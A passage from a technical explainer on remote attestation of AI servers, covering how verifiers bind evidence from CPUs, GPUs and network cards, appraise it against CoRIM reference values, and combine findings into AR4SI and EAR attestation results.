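2. The lead attester's certificate leads to a trust anchor, and its signature is valid.
3. The token contains the right nonce, and the lead attester's identifier and measurements are acceptable.
4. The two lists of names match, and each digest matches the evidence under that name.
5. Each component's evidence has a valid signature and certificate chain of its own, and contains the same nonce.
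6. The identity that each component has proved is the one that the verifier expects under that name.

In check 4, the verifier hashes the accelerator's 677 bytes of evidence and gets a value that starts with `a24620`. In check 5, it opens the accelerator's token, which contains the nonce `00` to `1f` again, this time signed by the accelerator itself. The network card would fail check 5 because its placeholder contains no real signature.

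The verifier can't complete check 6 from the bundle alone, because the bundle doesn't include a list of expected identities. It has only an address where the verifier might find one, and Sun and colleagues allow the verifier to treat this address as a hint but not as an authority.

The signed part of the token contains a fingerprint of the lead attester's certificate, and in check 2 the verifier compares it with the certificate in the bundle. Without this comparison, an attacker who persuaded a careless certificate authority to issue a second certificate for the same public key, under a different name, could attach that certificate to a genuine token and make the machine appear to be a different one.

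### Four faults

The checks can be tested against four faults: a missing component, old evidence, a wrong label, and a genuine component in the wrong machine. Three of these have two versions, which the checks handle differently.

| Fault | Which check catches it? | What else does the verifier need? |
|---|---|---|
| The lead attester listed a component, but its evidence is missing | 4 | Nothing |
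| A component is missing from both lists | None | A platform composition endorsement |
| The collector replays an old bundle | 3 | Nothing |
| The collector puts a component's old evidence in a new bundle | 5 | Nothing |
| A component appears under the wrong name | 6 | A platform composition endorsement, or another trusted record of identities |
| A component from another machine stands in for the expected one | 6 | The same |
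| The expected component now sits in another machine | None | A hardware binding |

Suppose one of eight GPUs is running modified firmware and the operator wants to hide it. If the collector deletes that GPU's evidence after the lead attester has signed, the lists no longer match and check 4 fails. But if the collector leaves the GPU out from the start and asks the lead attester to sign for seven, both lists have seven GPUs and nothing in the bundle is wrong. To detect the omission, the verifier needs a platform composition endorsement, a signed statement of which components the machine should contain.

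Nonces deal well with old evidence, provided that the verifier checks the nonce in every piece of evidence and in the token. For example, evidence from a GB200 switch tray would fail check 5 if the tray's management controller had chosen the nonce itself.

The drawback is that some components can't sign a nonce. AMD's MA35D accelerator card, for example, returns only unsigned measurements. Sun and colleagues require a shared nonce only for "nonce-capable" components, which seems to allow evidence from other components without one, but they also tell verifiers to reject any evidence without a matching nonce. A server with such a card would have to leave the card's evidence out of the bundle, and the composition endorsement would have to allow for the omission.

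The collector can put the wrong labels on genuine components. For example, a server might have two network cards, one connected to the internet and one used only for internal storage. The verifier's policy accepts slightly old firmware on the storage card but not on the other. If the internet-facing card has the old firmware, the collector can swap the two labels. Checks 1 to 5 still pass because both cards are genuine and in the machine. Check 6 catches the swap only if the verifier has a trusted record of which card belongs under which name. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that without such a record, "this profile alone cannot detect such substitution."

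**A component in another machine.** The collector can forward the nonce over a network to a GPU in a different server, and that GPU will sign it. If the verifier expected a different GPU, check 6 fails. But an operator could register eight GPUs for a server, move two of them to another building, and forward the verifier's requests to them there. All six checks would still pass, because the GPUs are the expected ones, have good firmware and signed the right nonce. Sun and colleagues exclude physical location from their draft's scope, and say that anyone who needs it must add a binding in the hardware or in the link between the parts.

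The lead attester's signature adds two kinds of information to a shared nonce: an identity for the machine, which the verifier can use to find the right composition endorsement, and evidence about the platform's own firmware. The signature also stops anyone from changing the set of component evidence afterwards, though the set may have been misleading from the start. Someone who stole the lead attester's key could make up the names, digests and platform measurements, but they still couldn't forge a component's signature.

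SPDM 1.0 and 1.1 leave a smaller gap. Their signature on the measurements doesn't cover the opening negotiation, so the collector has to supply a separate record of it that the device hasn't signed. A dishonest collector could alter that record, for example to hide that someone had steered the device towards a weaker algorithm. Sun and colleagues recommend that verifiers require SPDM 1.2 or later if this risk matters. This would exclude ConnectX network cards if they follow NVIDIA's documentation, which specifies SPDM 1.1.

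### A signed list of parts

Sun and colleagues suggest basing the composition endorsement on the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), the IETF's draft format for reference values and endorsements, but they don't define a format themselves. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a "domain membership triple" that could provide much of what the endorsement needs. It names a group, called a domain, and lists its members. An integrator, the company that assembles the server, could sign a triple that lists the server's root of trust, GPUs and network cards. Domains can contain other domains, so a rack can have servers as its members, but no domain may contain itself, even indirectly.

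To use these triples, the verifier looks for evidence that matches each member. If every member has a match, the verifier adds the domain to its set of accepted facts. It then goes through the remaining triples again, since a newly accepted server may complete a rack, and stops when a pass adds nothing.

Because of how this procedure works, the verifier's owner has to take care over three things:

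- A missing member doesn't make the appraisal fail. The verifier just never accepts the domain, so the owner's policy has to require the domain explicitly.
- An extra component doesn't prevent a match. If the server has a third network card that the integrator never listed, the other members still match. The policy needs its own rule against unlisted parts, and even that rule can't catch a part that sends no evidence.
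- The list has to distinguish between identical parts. A member's entry can give just a model, or it can identify one individual part, for instance by serial number. The matching ignores any detail that the entry leaves out. As the rule is written, one GPU's evidence could satisfy eight entries that give only the model.

CoRIM can also record which attestation keys a manufacturer or integrator installed in each component. A verifier could use these records for check 6. If the key that signed the evidence under `env.nic.0` is the key on record for that card, the label is right. Someone still has to record which CoRIM entry corresponds to `env.nic.0`, because Sun and colleagues keep these labels separate from CoRIM's identifiers.

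When a technician replaces a card, the new one has a different key, so check 6 will fail until someone issues a new endorsement. The integrator may no longer be involved by then, which leaves the operator as the obvious party to sign the new list. That may be good enough when the operator is checking its own servers, but an outsider checking the operator would have only the operator's word about what the machine should contain.

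Platform certificates from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body behind the TPM, are an older version of the same idea. The manufacturer signs a list of the computer's parts, typically with their makers, models and serial numbers, and links the list to the computer's TPM. Later certificates can record changes. A buyer can compare the list with the hardware the computer reports, and may discover that someone swapped a part during shipping. A malicious card could copy the serial number of the card it replaced but not that card's private key, so a list of keys is stronger evidence than a list of serial numbers.

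### One part's key inside another's report

Evidence from two parts can also be joined directly, without a lead attester for the whole machine. Many attestation reports have a small field for data that the caller supplies, such as the 64 bytes in a TDX report. Software in a protected virtual machine could fill that field with

d = SHA-384(nonce ‖ K),

where K is the public key of another component, such as a TPM. The CPU's report then covers d, and the TPM signs its own quote with the private key that matches K. The verifier computes d for itself and checks that it matches.

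The strength of this link depends on the software that supplied K, because the CPU hardware signs whatever is in the field, even the key of a TPM in a different machine. The link is much stronger if the CPU also measured that software and the verifier recognises it as a program that gets K only from a component it has checked locally.

Shang, Lin and colleagues built an early system of this kind, *CCxTrust* (2024). They were concerned that an attacker could pair a CPU's report from one machine with a TPM's quote from another. They propose combining the two either by having the TPM include the CPU's report in what it signs, or by including the TPM's quote in the CPU's report.

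For the version in which the TPM signs last, they extended the TPM's quote command so that it accepts a whole CPU report:

combined report = TPM2_CCQuote(selected registers, nonce, CPU report),

signed with the TPM's attestation key. Ordinary TPMs don't have this command, and Shang and colleagues implemented it using Microsoft's software version of a TPM. It took 271 lines of Rust and 61 lines of C. A standard quote does have a short field for caller-supplied data, so it could cover a hash of the nonce and the CPU's report without any change to the TPM.

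They measured the cost on a server with an AMD EPYC processor, using SEV-SNP and a virtual TPM, which is a TPM implemented in software:

| Step | CPU report alone | TPM quote alone | The two added together | Combined report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing it | 10 ms | 15 ms | 25 ms | 19 ms |
| Verifying it | 7 ms | 11 ms | 18 ms | 16 ms |

Producing the combined report was 24% faster than producing the two separately, because the software makes one request instead of two. Verifying it was about 11% faster. So combining these two reports adds no time, at least with a virtual TPM. Physical TPM chips are slower, and in a separate test with many nodes, attesting a TPM took about ten times as long as attesting a CPU.

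It's less clear that the design stops the attack. An attacker who controls the host could give the local TPM a report from another machine's CPU, and the TPM would sign it. To detect this, the verifier needs to know which CPU and TPM belong together. In CCxTrust, the cluster's owner runs a certificate authority that enrols both chips when a server joins, so the owner could record the pairing. Shang and colleagues prove three theorems about how the authority issues certificates, how the verifier issues its result, and whether the report came after the request, but none covers whether the two chips are in the same machine.

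*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a later design that directly addresses that question. It considers an operator who runs a TDX virtual machine on a computer at home, where physical attacks are possible, but claims that it is in a cloud data centre. To support the claim, the operator forwards all TPM requests to a real cloud server. Both machines produce genuine reports, but the operator presents them as coming from a single machine.

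Their defence, which they built on Google Cloud servers, works in four steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that provides virtual TPMs. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of the public half.
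3. The virtual machine puts a hash of that public key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, the signatures, the hash and the registers. It also checks that the cloud provider issued a certificate for the physical TPM.

If the operator forwards a request to a server whose virtual TPM has a different key, the quote won't match the hash in the TDX report. If the operator modifies the hypervisor or the virtual TPM program, registers 17 and 18 change and the key stops working.

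The verifier also compares two records of the virtual machine's boot, one in the virtual TPM's registers and one in TDX's run-time registers. A mismatch reveals a crude attempt to combine evidence from two machines. But Rezabek and colleagues stress that these values can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same ones. To identify the machine, they rely on the provider's certificate for the TPM and on a hardware identifier in the TDX report.

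Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an accepted pair of reports comes from one physical machine. One important assumption is that the cloud provider issues its certificates correctly and doesn't tamper with its own hardware. A customer of a large cloud company might accept this, but an inspector checking up on that company couldn't. The design also doesn't work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks run-time registers. It joins only the CPU and the TPM, so GPUs and network cards would need something else.

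### Binding a device to the link it uses

The most direct approach for a GPU is to bind its evidence to the connection that carries its work. This is part of device assignment, which gives a protected virtual machine direct use of a device. Poirier and colleagues designed their evidence format for device assignment, since the virtual machine should know a device's identity and firmware before trusting it. In the version the IETF (2026) published in May, their token contains one nonce and an entry for each device, and a larger platform token can enclose it. Sun and colleagues' bundle can carry such a token as one component's evidence.

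The token describes the device, and a separate protocol secures the connection. One such protocol is TDISP, from PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe. Trusted code on the CPU's side opens an SPDM session with the device and uses the session to set up encryption keys for the PCIe link between them. The device then locks its configuration. The virtual machine lets the device read and write its protected memory only after checking the device's evidence.

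This makes the relay attack much less useful. An operator could still try to forward the traffic to a GPU in another building, but would have to relay everything the virtual machine sends, at a speed the PCIe link can tolerate, rather than one short signed message. The GPU at the far end would still be the one that attested, because no other device has the keys to decrypt the traffic. TDISP therefore gives the virtual machine good reason to believe that its work is running on the GPU it checked, although it doesn't measure how far away that GPU is.

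The protection applies only to devices that a virtual machine is using. A ninth GPU that the operator keeps for other purposes never goes through the process, so counting the GPUs in a server still requires a list of parts. Sun and colleagues treat combining their composite token with TDISP as out of scope. Kostal and colleagues' profile for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs standardises the result of verification, which comes after the evidence is bound.

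## How does a verifier check evidence against reference values and endorsements?

Once a verifier has identified which components belong to a server, it has to decide whether each one is in an acceptable state. In the simplest case, it looks up a firmware hash in a list of acceptable hashes. A whole server is harder to check because the lists come from several manufacturers and some measurements aren't on any list. Some relevant facts, such as a laboratory's certification of a chip, don't appear in the evidence.

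The CoRIM draft by Birkholz and colleagues describes the format in which manufacturers publish reference values and endorsements, and a procedure for using them. Version 12, from November 2026, is in last call, the final round of comments before the IETF's attestation working group submits a draft for approval.

### Actual state and reference state

A network card runs one firmware image at a time, but a verifier may accept any of three releases. In Thaler and colleagues' terms, the card's current firmware is actual state, which has exactly one value per claim for a given device at a given time. (A list of files counts as one value.) The three releases are reference state, which has a set of values for each claim that the verifier should allow or disallow.

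If v is the value that a device reports, the comparison can take forms such as:

- v ∈ A, where A is the set of allowed values
- v ∉ D, where D is the set of disallowed values
- min ≤ v ≤ max

The same distinction applies to keys. The root keys a verifier accepts are reference state, and the root key at the end of a device's certificate chain is actual state.

If a program stored the three acceptable hashes alongside the card's own hash without distinguishing them, it might later treat the card as running all three releases. The CoRIM procedure avoids this error by never copying reference values into its record of the device.

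### How a manufacturer builds a CoRIM

A CoRIM is a file in CBOR, a compact binary format, and normally has its creator's signature. Other organisations, such as the company that assembled the server, can sign the same file. It contains one or more tags. A module tag (CoMID) describes hardware or firmware, and other types of tag describe software or list the tags currently in force. Simplified, a CoRIM for a network card might look like this:

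```
Signed CoRIM
  signer          the card's manufacturer
  identifier      example-nic-2026-11
  valid until     30 November 2027
  profile         rules for reading this manufacturer's values
  module tag      identifier and version number
    reference values
      environment     all cards of this model
      measurements    11  firmware hash        51aa...
                      14  debug token status   00000000
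```

The statements in a module tag are called triples because each links a subject to an object through a relation, which the triple's type implies. The subject is an environment, the draft's term for a part of the machine with its own measurements. A triple can identify the environment by class (such as a model), by instance (one individual part) or by group. Each measurement can have a key that distinguishes it from the others, such as its SPDM index.

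| Type of triple | What it links to the environment | Must every CoRIM verifier support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | The measurements to expect | Yes |
| Endorsed values | Further facts about it | Yes |
| Conditional endorsement | Further facts, if named environments are in a given state | Yes |
| Conditional endorsement series | Further facts that depend on which of several values it reports | No |
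| Device identity or attestation key | The keys that someone installed in it | No |

Domain membership triples, which list the parts of a machine, are also optional.

A reference value triple describes one acceptable state of one environment, and each alternative state normally needs its own triple. If releases A and B for a card have different configuration hashes, the manufacturer writes two triples. A card with release A's firmware and release B's configuration would match neither triple.

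A manufacturer that has published a wrong hash can correct it by reissuing the tag with a higher version number, or by issuing a new tag that declares that it replaces the old one.

### The four phases

During an appraisal, the verifier keeps a working record of claims about the machine, which Birkholz and colleagues call the Appraisal Claims Set. The record starts empty, and the verifier fills it in four phases:

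1. **Validate the inputs.** The verifier checks the signatures on the evidence and the CoRIMs. It discards anything that has expired, that an authorised source has revoked, or that comes from a source it doesn't accept. It converts the rest into one internal format.
2. **Enter the evidence.** Every claim in the valid evidence goes into the record, whatever its value, under the key of the device that signed it.
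3. **Corroborate the evidence.** The verifier compares each reference value triple with the evidence. If the whole triple matches, the verifier enters the matched claims again, this time under the key of the reference value provider.
4. **Add endorsed values.** The verifier compares each endorsement's conditions with the record. If the record meets them all, the verifier adds the endorser's facts under the endorser's key.

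The verifier then applies its owner's policy to the completed record.

In phase 1, the verifier has to translate SPDM measurements, TDX quotes and other kinds of evidence into a common form. Unlike the collector, it can do this safely because it has already checked the signatures. The CoRIM draft doesn't define the translations, so each kind of evidence needs a separate specification.

The verifier's owner can also require an activation list, which names the tags to use. The verifier activates every tag on the list or none of them. For an AI server, the integrator could sign one list covering the tags from the makers of the CPU, GPU and network cards. The verifier would then ignore any tag the integrator hadn't approved.

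In phase 3, the new entry contains the value the device reported. If the reference value is "at least 5" and the CPU reports 7, the verifier enters 7, because "at least 5" is only the condition the CPU's value has to meet.

In phase 4, the verifier handles conditional endorsements, which cover facts that hold only for some devices or configurations. Thaler and colleagues give the example of a security certification that applies only if a device's serial number is in a certain range and its firmware has a certain configuration. The endorser sets these conditions because they determine when its statement applies, not whether the device is trustworthy. A fact added by one endorsement may satisfy the condition of another, so the verifier repeats the process until it adds no new facts. It can avoid the repetition by sorting the endorsements first.

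An endorser can use a conditional endorsement series to describe known flaws, for example by stating that version 1.0 of a component has a particular vulnerability and version 2.0 has none. The verifier checks the conditions in order and stops at the first match, so the endorser has to put the most precise condition first.

### Why every claim has a named source

Each entry in the record includes its "authority", usually the key or certificate of whoever asserted the claim. The verifier needs this to distinguish a network card's claim about itself from one that the manufacturer has corroborated.

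The authority also matters because a verifier may trust an organisation to vouch for some components but not others. In an example from Thaler and colleagues, an operating system vendor may endorse its own software but not the hardware. A verifier might accept a power supply maker's key for reference values about power supplies. If that company, or a thief with its key, signed a CoRIM listing a tampered network card's hash as good, the comparison in phase 3 would succeed. The verifier would have to either reject the CoRIM in phase 1 or notice in the record that the wrong company had corroborated the card.

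The verifier's owner must set the rules for who may vouch for what. If the card's evidence could specify its own endorser, an attacker could choose one that would approve the tampered firmware.

The CoRIM draft leaves part of this process unfinished. In phase 4, an endorsement's condition can match a claim that only the device has made. An endorser might want its endorsement to apply only if the manufacturer has corroborated that claim, and the format has a field for naming the required authority. But the pseudocode that converts an ordinary conditional endorsement drops this field, and an editorial note still leaves open where the verifier should compare authorities.

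Two endorsements from the same source can also conflict. An endorser might declare a firmware hash trustworthy in March and untrustworthy in June, after someone finds a flaw. Both signatures remain valid, so the verifier needs validity dates or some other way to tell which endorsement is current. Dates don't help if the March endorsement hasn't expired and whoever passes on the endorsements withholds the June one. Thaler and colleagues suggest getting endorsements from a source trusted to supply the current set, or checking a revocation list or sequence number.

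### Matching rules

As with membership triples, the verifier ignores any detail or measurement that a triple leaves out, so a triple for a model of card matches any card of that model. But everything the triple does mention must match. The rules for individual values are:

| Reference value | The reported value v matches if |
|---|---|
| Exact value r | v = r |
| Set of values | v equals one of them |
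| Range from a to b | a ≤ v ≤ b; either end can be open |
| Exact security version number r | v = r |
| Minimum security version number m | v ≥ m |
| Hashes | Both sides share at least one hash algorithm, and the hashes agree for every shared algorithm |
| Flags, such as "debug mode: off" | v includes every listed flag, with the same setting |
| Bytes r with a mask k | v and r have the same length, and v AND k = r AND k |
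| Version name, such as "1.10" | v is the same name |

If the reference value sets a minimum security version of 5, a component that reports 5 or 7 passes and one that reports 4 fails. If it requires exactly 5, a component that reports 7 also fails, even though its firmware is probably safer. The verifier can't compare version names instead of these counters, because manufacturers number releases differently and it can't assume it knows which name is later.

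If a device reports both a SHA-256 hash and a SHA-384 hash, and the CoRIM contains both, then both must match. This rule guards against downgrade attacks, in which an attacker who has broken the weaker algorithm passes the check without matching the stronger hash.

The rule for flags treats missing information as a mismatch. If a CPU doesn't report whether debug mode is on, it fails a check that debug mode is off. Similarly, if the verifier doesn't recognise a type of value, it must treat the comparison as failed.

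Some CoRIMs don't use these rules. The security version number for the ConnectX-8's main firmware is entry 10, a single byte, and NVIDIA's CoRIM files hold measurements in their original encoding. Comparing those bytes directly would only test whether they are equal, so a verifier would have to decode the number before applying a minimum.

### An example with three components

Birkholz and colleagues work through an appraisal of a small device from a fictional company, Acme. Acme publishes two acceptable firmware hashes, and a certifier states that devices with the first hash have a security certificate. The device reports the first hash, so the final record contains the device's claim, Acme's corroboration and the certificate number. A device with the second hash would have Acme's corroboration but no certificate.

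The same procedure works for a server with an Intel CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and a ConnectX-8 card. In this example the values and certificates are fictional, but the card's entry numbers are the real ones. After phase 1, the record is empty and the verifier has these statements ready:

| Signer | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intel | CPU: TDX module security version at least 5, debug mode off |
| NVIDIA | GPU: VBIOS hash `7c1e...` |
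| NVIDIA | GPU: driver firmware hash `b20f...` |
| NVIDIA | Card, release A: entry 11 is `51aa...` and entry 14 is all zeros |
| NVIDIA | Card, release B: entry 11 is `9f03...` and entry 14 is all zeros |
| Test laboratory | If a GPU's VBIOS hash is `7c1e...`, it has certificate L-204 |
| Test laboratory | If a card's entry 11 is `51aa...`, it has certificate L-117 |

The verifier only ever adds to the record, so each phase keeps the entries above it:

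```
     Part   Claim                             Value       Asserted by

After phase 2
 1   CPU    TDX module security version       7           CPU
 2   CPU    debug mode                        off         CPU
 3   GPU    VBIOS hash                        7c1e...     GPU
 4   GPU    driver firmware hash              b20f...     GPU
 5   card   11, firmware hash                 e4d9...     card
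 6   card   14, debug token status            00000000    card
 7   card   18, lowest security versions      010102      card

After phase 3, the record also has
 8   CPU    TDX module security version       7           Intel
 9   CPU    debug mode                        off         Intel
10   GPU    VBIOS hash                        7c1e...     NVIDIA
11   GPU    driver firmware hash              b20f...     NVIDIA

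After phase 4, the record also has
12   GPU    certificate                       L-204       test laboratory
```

The CPU passes because 7 ≥ 5 and debug mode is off. Both of the GPU's hashes match, so it also meets the condition for the laboratory's certificate.

The card's firmware hash, `e4d9...`, doesn't match release A or release B, so the verifier adds nothing about the card in phase 3. The card's debug token status is all zeros, as both releases require, but a triple has to match as a whole, so the verifier doesn't corroborate that claim either. In phase 4, the card doesn't meet the condition for certificate L-117.

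This procedure needs extra care when a server has identical parts. Suppose the server had a second ConnectX-8 card with good firmware. NVIDIA's triple gives only the model, and in phase 3 the verifier copies that description into the new entry. The record would then show that NVIDIA had corroborated a ConnectX-8's firmware, but not which card's. So a policy that only looks for a corroborated ConnectX-8 would accept a server with one good card and one tampered card. Even if both cards were good, the record would have only one corroborated entry, because the verifier merges duplicates. A safer policy starts with each card's own evidence and looks for a corroborated entry with the same values.

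### Matched, contradicted, or no reference value

In the example's final record, only the card vouches for entries 5, 6 and 7. But entry 5 matches none of the reference values for its measurement, entry 6 matches its reference values, and entry 7 has none to compare with. The record doesn't show these differences because it doesn't include failed comparisons.

To report the difference, the verifier has to go back to the reference values. For each measurement, it can collect the set R of values that authorised providers have published for that measurement on that kind of component. The outcome is then:

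- **matched**, if the reported value satisfies some value in R
- **contradicted**, if R has values but the reported value satisfies none of them
- **no reference value**, if R is empty

This check is useful for explaining a failure but shouldn't replace the comparison of whole triples, which catches bad combinations of good values.

A match shows only that the device's measurements agree with the reference values. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a modified kernel module passed the check because the device had not measured the modification.

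A contradiction may be a sign of tampering, but there are more ordinary explanations. The firmware may be too old, or so new that the verifier doesn't have its reference values yet. The verifier may also have picked the wrong tag. NVIDIA warns that comparing an NVSwitch's measurements with the tag for the CPU's boot firmware will always fail. Even a tag for the right model can be wrong if it's for a different version of the measurement format. On the ConnectX-8, for example, all the bits of entry 14 are set in format 1.1.0, which gives the entry no meaning, but they should all be clear from format 1.2.0 onwards. Entry 1 gives the format version, so the verifier should check that entry first.

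A measurement may have no reference value because the manufacturer never publishes one, or because the verifier doesn't have the right CoRIM. If the card's CoRIM had expired, for example, the verifier would discard it in phase 1. The verifier would then classify the bad firmware hash in entry 5 as having no reference value instead of as contradicted, although the card hadn't changed.

The CoRIM draft is also inconsistent about what the verifier should copy in phase 3. Under the rule, the verifier copies the whole list of measurements from the matching evidence, but in the worked example it copies only the measurement that matched. If the card in the server example had good firmware, following the rule would also put the card's entry 18 into the record under NVIDIA's authority, even though NVIDIA publishes no value for it. Copying only the matched measurements avoids this.

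### What NVIDIA's "ignore" instruction leaves unchecked

NVIDIA tells verifiers of the GB200 switch tray to ignore measurements without a reference value. This makes sense because serial numbers differ between devices, so a verifier that treated every measurement without a reference value as a failure would reject every tray.

But some measurements without reference values are relevant to security, as NVIDIA's network devices show. The BlueField-3 returns 11 measurements, and NVIDIA publishes no reference value for six of them:

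| Entry | What the BlueField-3 hashes |
|---|---|
| 5, 6 | Rollback counters for the network firmware and for the Arm processors' firmware |
| 7, 8 | Security configuration of the network part and of the Arm processors |
| 9, 10 | Security configuration of the security controller's first changeable code and of its runtime firmware |

NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that the manifest includes only measurements that affect the device's security. However, it omits six measurements, and some of these also affect security. Rollback counters limit how far an attacker can roll back the firmware, and a weak security configuration could matter as much as bad firmware. NVIDIA describes all six as "instance-based", so it probably omitted them because one published value wouldn't fit every device.

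The ConnectX-8 has similar gaps at entries 13 (the individual card's hardware configuration) and 18 (its lowest security versions). NVIDIA also publishes no reference value for entry 50, which describes the debug token configuration and includes a nonce and the card's unique identifier.

A verifier can still use some of these measurements. Entry 18 contains three readable numbers, so the owner can set a minimum for each. The hashes are harder to check because a hash of the rollback counters doesn't reveal their values. The owner could record each device's hashes when it joins the fleet and investigate any later change. That would detect changes but wouldn't show that the original configuration was good. A legitimate update that raised a counter would presumably change the hash too. An outside inspector would also need a reason to trust the hashes recorded at the start.

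The verifier's owner can choose not to follow NVIDIA's instruction. According to Thaler and colleagues, a reference value provider can suggest how to make a comparison, but the owner decides. The instruction applies only to the comparison, so a verifier can follow it and still use serial numbers to tell two switches apart.

The instruction becomes dangerous if a verifier applies it to measurements that should have reference values. Suppose the operator supplies the CoRIMs along with the evidence and leaves out the one for a tampered card. The verifier then has no reference values for the card, and if it ignores measurements without them, it finds nothing wrong. To prevent this, the owner's policy can list the measurements that must match for each kind of component, such as entries 2, 11 and 14 for a ConnectX-8. If the verifier has no reference value for one of them, the card shouldn't pass.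 For unlisted measurements without reference values, the verifier can report that it made no comparison.

### Software that implements the scheme

Birkholz and colleagues list one implementation, Veraison, an open-source project at the Linux Foundation. It has Go and Rust libraries for working with CoRIMs, and a library called `cover` that carries out the appraisal procedure. A command-line tool, `cocli`, can create, sign, verify and display CoRIMs. The developers describe the software as alpha-stage and compatible with version 06 of the draft, which is six versions behind the current one.

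NVIDIA's instructions for the switch tray use `cocli` only to read the files. The user removes the first six bytes of the signed CoRIM, extracts the module tags with `cocli` and displays each one as JSON. After deleting the first line, which isn't valid JSON, the user can compare the listed values with the measurements. NVIDIA doesn't provide a command for that comparison, so an operator with many trays would have to write one or use a verifier that already does the comparison.

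NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* states that the files for its network devices also follow version 06, though this may change once the IETF finalises the specification. Veraison and NVIDIA's files therefore use the same version, but a verifier based on version 12 may need separate code to read version 06 files.

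## How are the findings on each component turned into one verdict?

Once the verifier has compared the evidence with its reference values, it may have dozens of findings about one server. A relying party usually needs one answer, such as whether to release a decryption key. Two IETF drafts cover the step from findings to answer. One defines a common scale for findings, so that relying parties don't have to learn each manufacturer's terms. The other defines a signed message that carries the findings for every component and, optionally, a status for the whole machine.

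### A common scale for findings

The scale comes from Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, a draft known as AR4SI. The verifier sorts its findings about a component into up to eight categories and gives each category a number. Together, these numbers form the component's trustworthiness vector. The table shows the standard values:

| Category | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
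|---|---|---|---|
| configuration | 2: known and approved; 3: exposes no known vulnerabilities | 32: exposes known vulnerabilities; 36: the verifier can't see some security settings | 96: exposes unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| executables | 2: only approved code loaded, during boot and since; 3: the same, for boot only | 32: genuine code, some with known flaws; 33: unrecognised code | 96: code known to be bad |
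| file-system | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: files known to be bad |
| hardware | 2: genuine hardware and firmware | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised, but should be known |
| instance-identity | 2: recognised, not known to be compromised | | 96: key belongs to an untrustworthy device; 97: unrecognised, but should be known |
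| runtime-opaque | 2: memory encrypted and hidden from the host | 32: isolated from other programs, but not encrypted | 96: memory unacceptably visible |
| storage-opaque | 2: stored secrets encrypted, with keys kept in hardware | 32: encrypted without hardware keys | 96: some secrets unencrypted |
| sourced-data | 2: input comes from components with good appraisals | 32: input comes from unattested components, or ones with warnings | 96: input comes from contraindicated components |

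Each number is an integer from −128 to 127 and belongs to one of four tiers. Verifiers can use the negative numbers for reasons they define themselves.

| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values |
|---|---|---|
| None: the verifier makes no assertion | −1, 0, 1 | |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

Within the "none" tier, 0 means that the evidence was insufficient, 1 that it contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and −1 that the verifier malfunctioned. Voit and colleagues give a composite attester as an example of 1, since a verifier may be able to evaluate only some of its parts. Relying parties should treat 0 the same as a missing entry.

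If several values fit, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier that applies. A genuine chip with a known flaw fits both 2 and 32 under "hardware", so it gets 32.

The numbers are labels, so software can't identify the worst finding by picking the largest number. For example, −100 means contraindicated, although it is smaller than 2. A 3 under "executables" describes a narrower check than a 2, not a worse grade.

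Suppose a network card has a valid certificate chain, but its firmware hash matches neither of the manufacturer's two releases. The verifier could give the card a score of 2 for hardware and a warning score of 33 for executables. If the hash is on a list of known malicious firmware, the executables score should be 96. The draft doesn't require the verifier to prove how it chose a number, or even share its logic, so two verifiers could score the same evidence differently.

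### One message for the whole server

The format for the message comes from Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*. An EAT Attestation Result (EAR) is an Entity Attestation Token that the verifier signs, with a separate appraisal for each component. For a small server with one GPU, a simplified version might look like this:

```
Signed by the verifier
  verifier        example verifier, build 1.4
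  issued at       5 December 2026, 10:00
  nonce           chosen by the relying party
  overall status  warning
  components
    cpu     affirming   hardware 2, executables 2
    gpu_0   affirming   hardware 2, executables 2
    nic_0   warning     hardware 2, executables 33
    bmc     none        executables 1
```

Here `nic_0` is the network card with unrecognised firmware, and `bmc` is a management controller whose evidence this verifier can't interpret.

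A component's status can be no better than the worst entry in its vector, and the overall status can be no better than that of the worst component. Both rules set an upper limit, so a verifier may report a lower status than the entries require. In an example from Veraison's code library, a component has genuine hardware (2) but is still contraindicated because its identity and configuration both score 96.

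Each appraisal can also include:

- the identifiers of the policies that the verifier applied, in order
- the nonce from the component's evidence, which shows how fresh the evidence is (the nonce at the top of the message shows how fresh the result is)
- claims that the verifier took from the evidence, and separately, claims that it added itself

An optional map can show which components are parts of which others.

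An "affirming" status can cover very little. Fossati and colleagues give an example with two components from Arm's technology for protected virtual machines: the underlying platform and the protected virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm. The realm's status is "affirming", but its vector has only one entry, a 2 for identity. The platform's verifier may have no reference values for the customer's code, so it makes no claim about that code, and they leave it to the relying party to complete the appraisal. A relying party that reads only the status could easily assume that someone had already checked the code.

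The verifier must include the vector unless whoever requests the appraisal asks to leave it out, which Fossati and colleagues don't recommend. In May 2026 the IETF listed their draft as a working-group document waiting for another document it refers to. Veraison's Go library for these results was still at the alpha stage.

### Four rules for combining findings

Let C be the set of components in the result, and s(i) the status of component i. The table applies four possible rules to the small server above.

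| Rule | Formal statement | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Pass if s(i) = affirming for every i in C | Fail |
| Worst finding governs | Overall status = the worst s(i) for i in C | Warning, if "none" doesn't count as worse |
| Some components required | Accept if every i in R is in C with s(i) = affirming, and no i in D has s(i) = contraindicated | Accept, if R contains only the CPU and GPU |
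| Relying party decides | The verifier sends s(i) and the vector for every i in C; each relying party p applies its own function f_p | Depends on p |

R is the set of required components, and D is the set of components that can disqualify the server.

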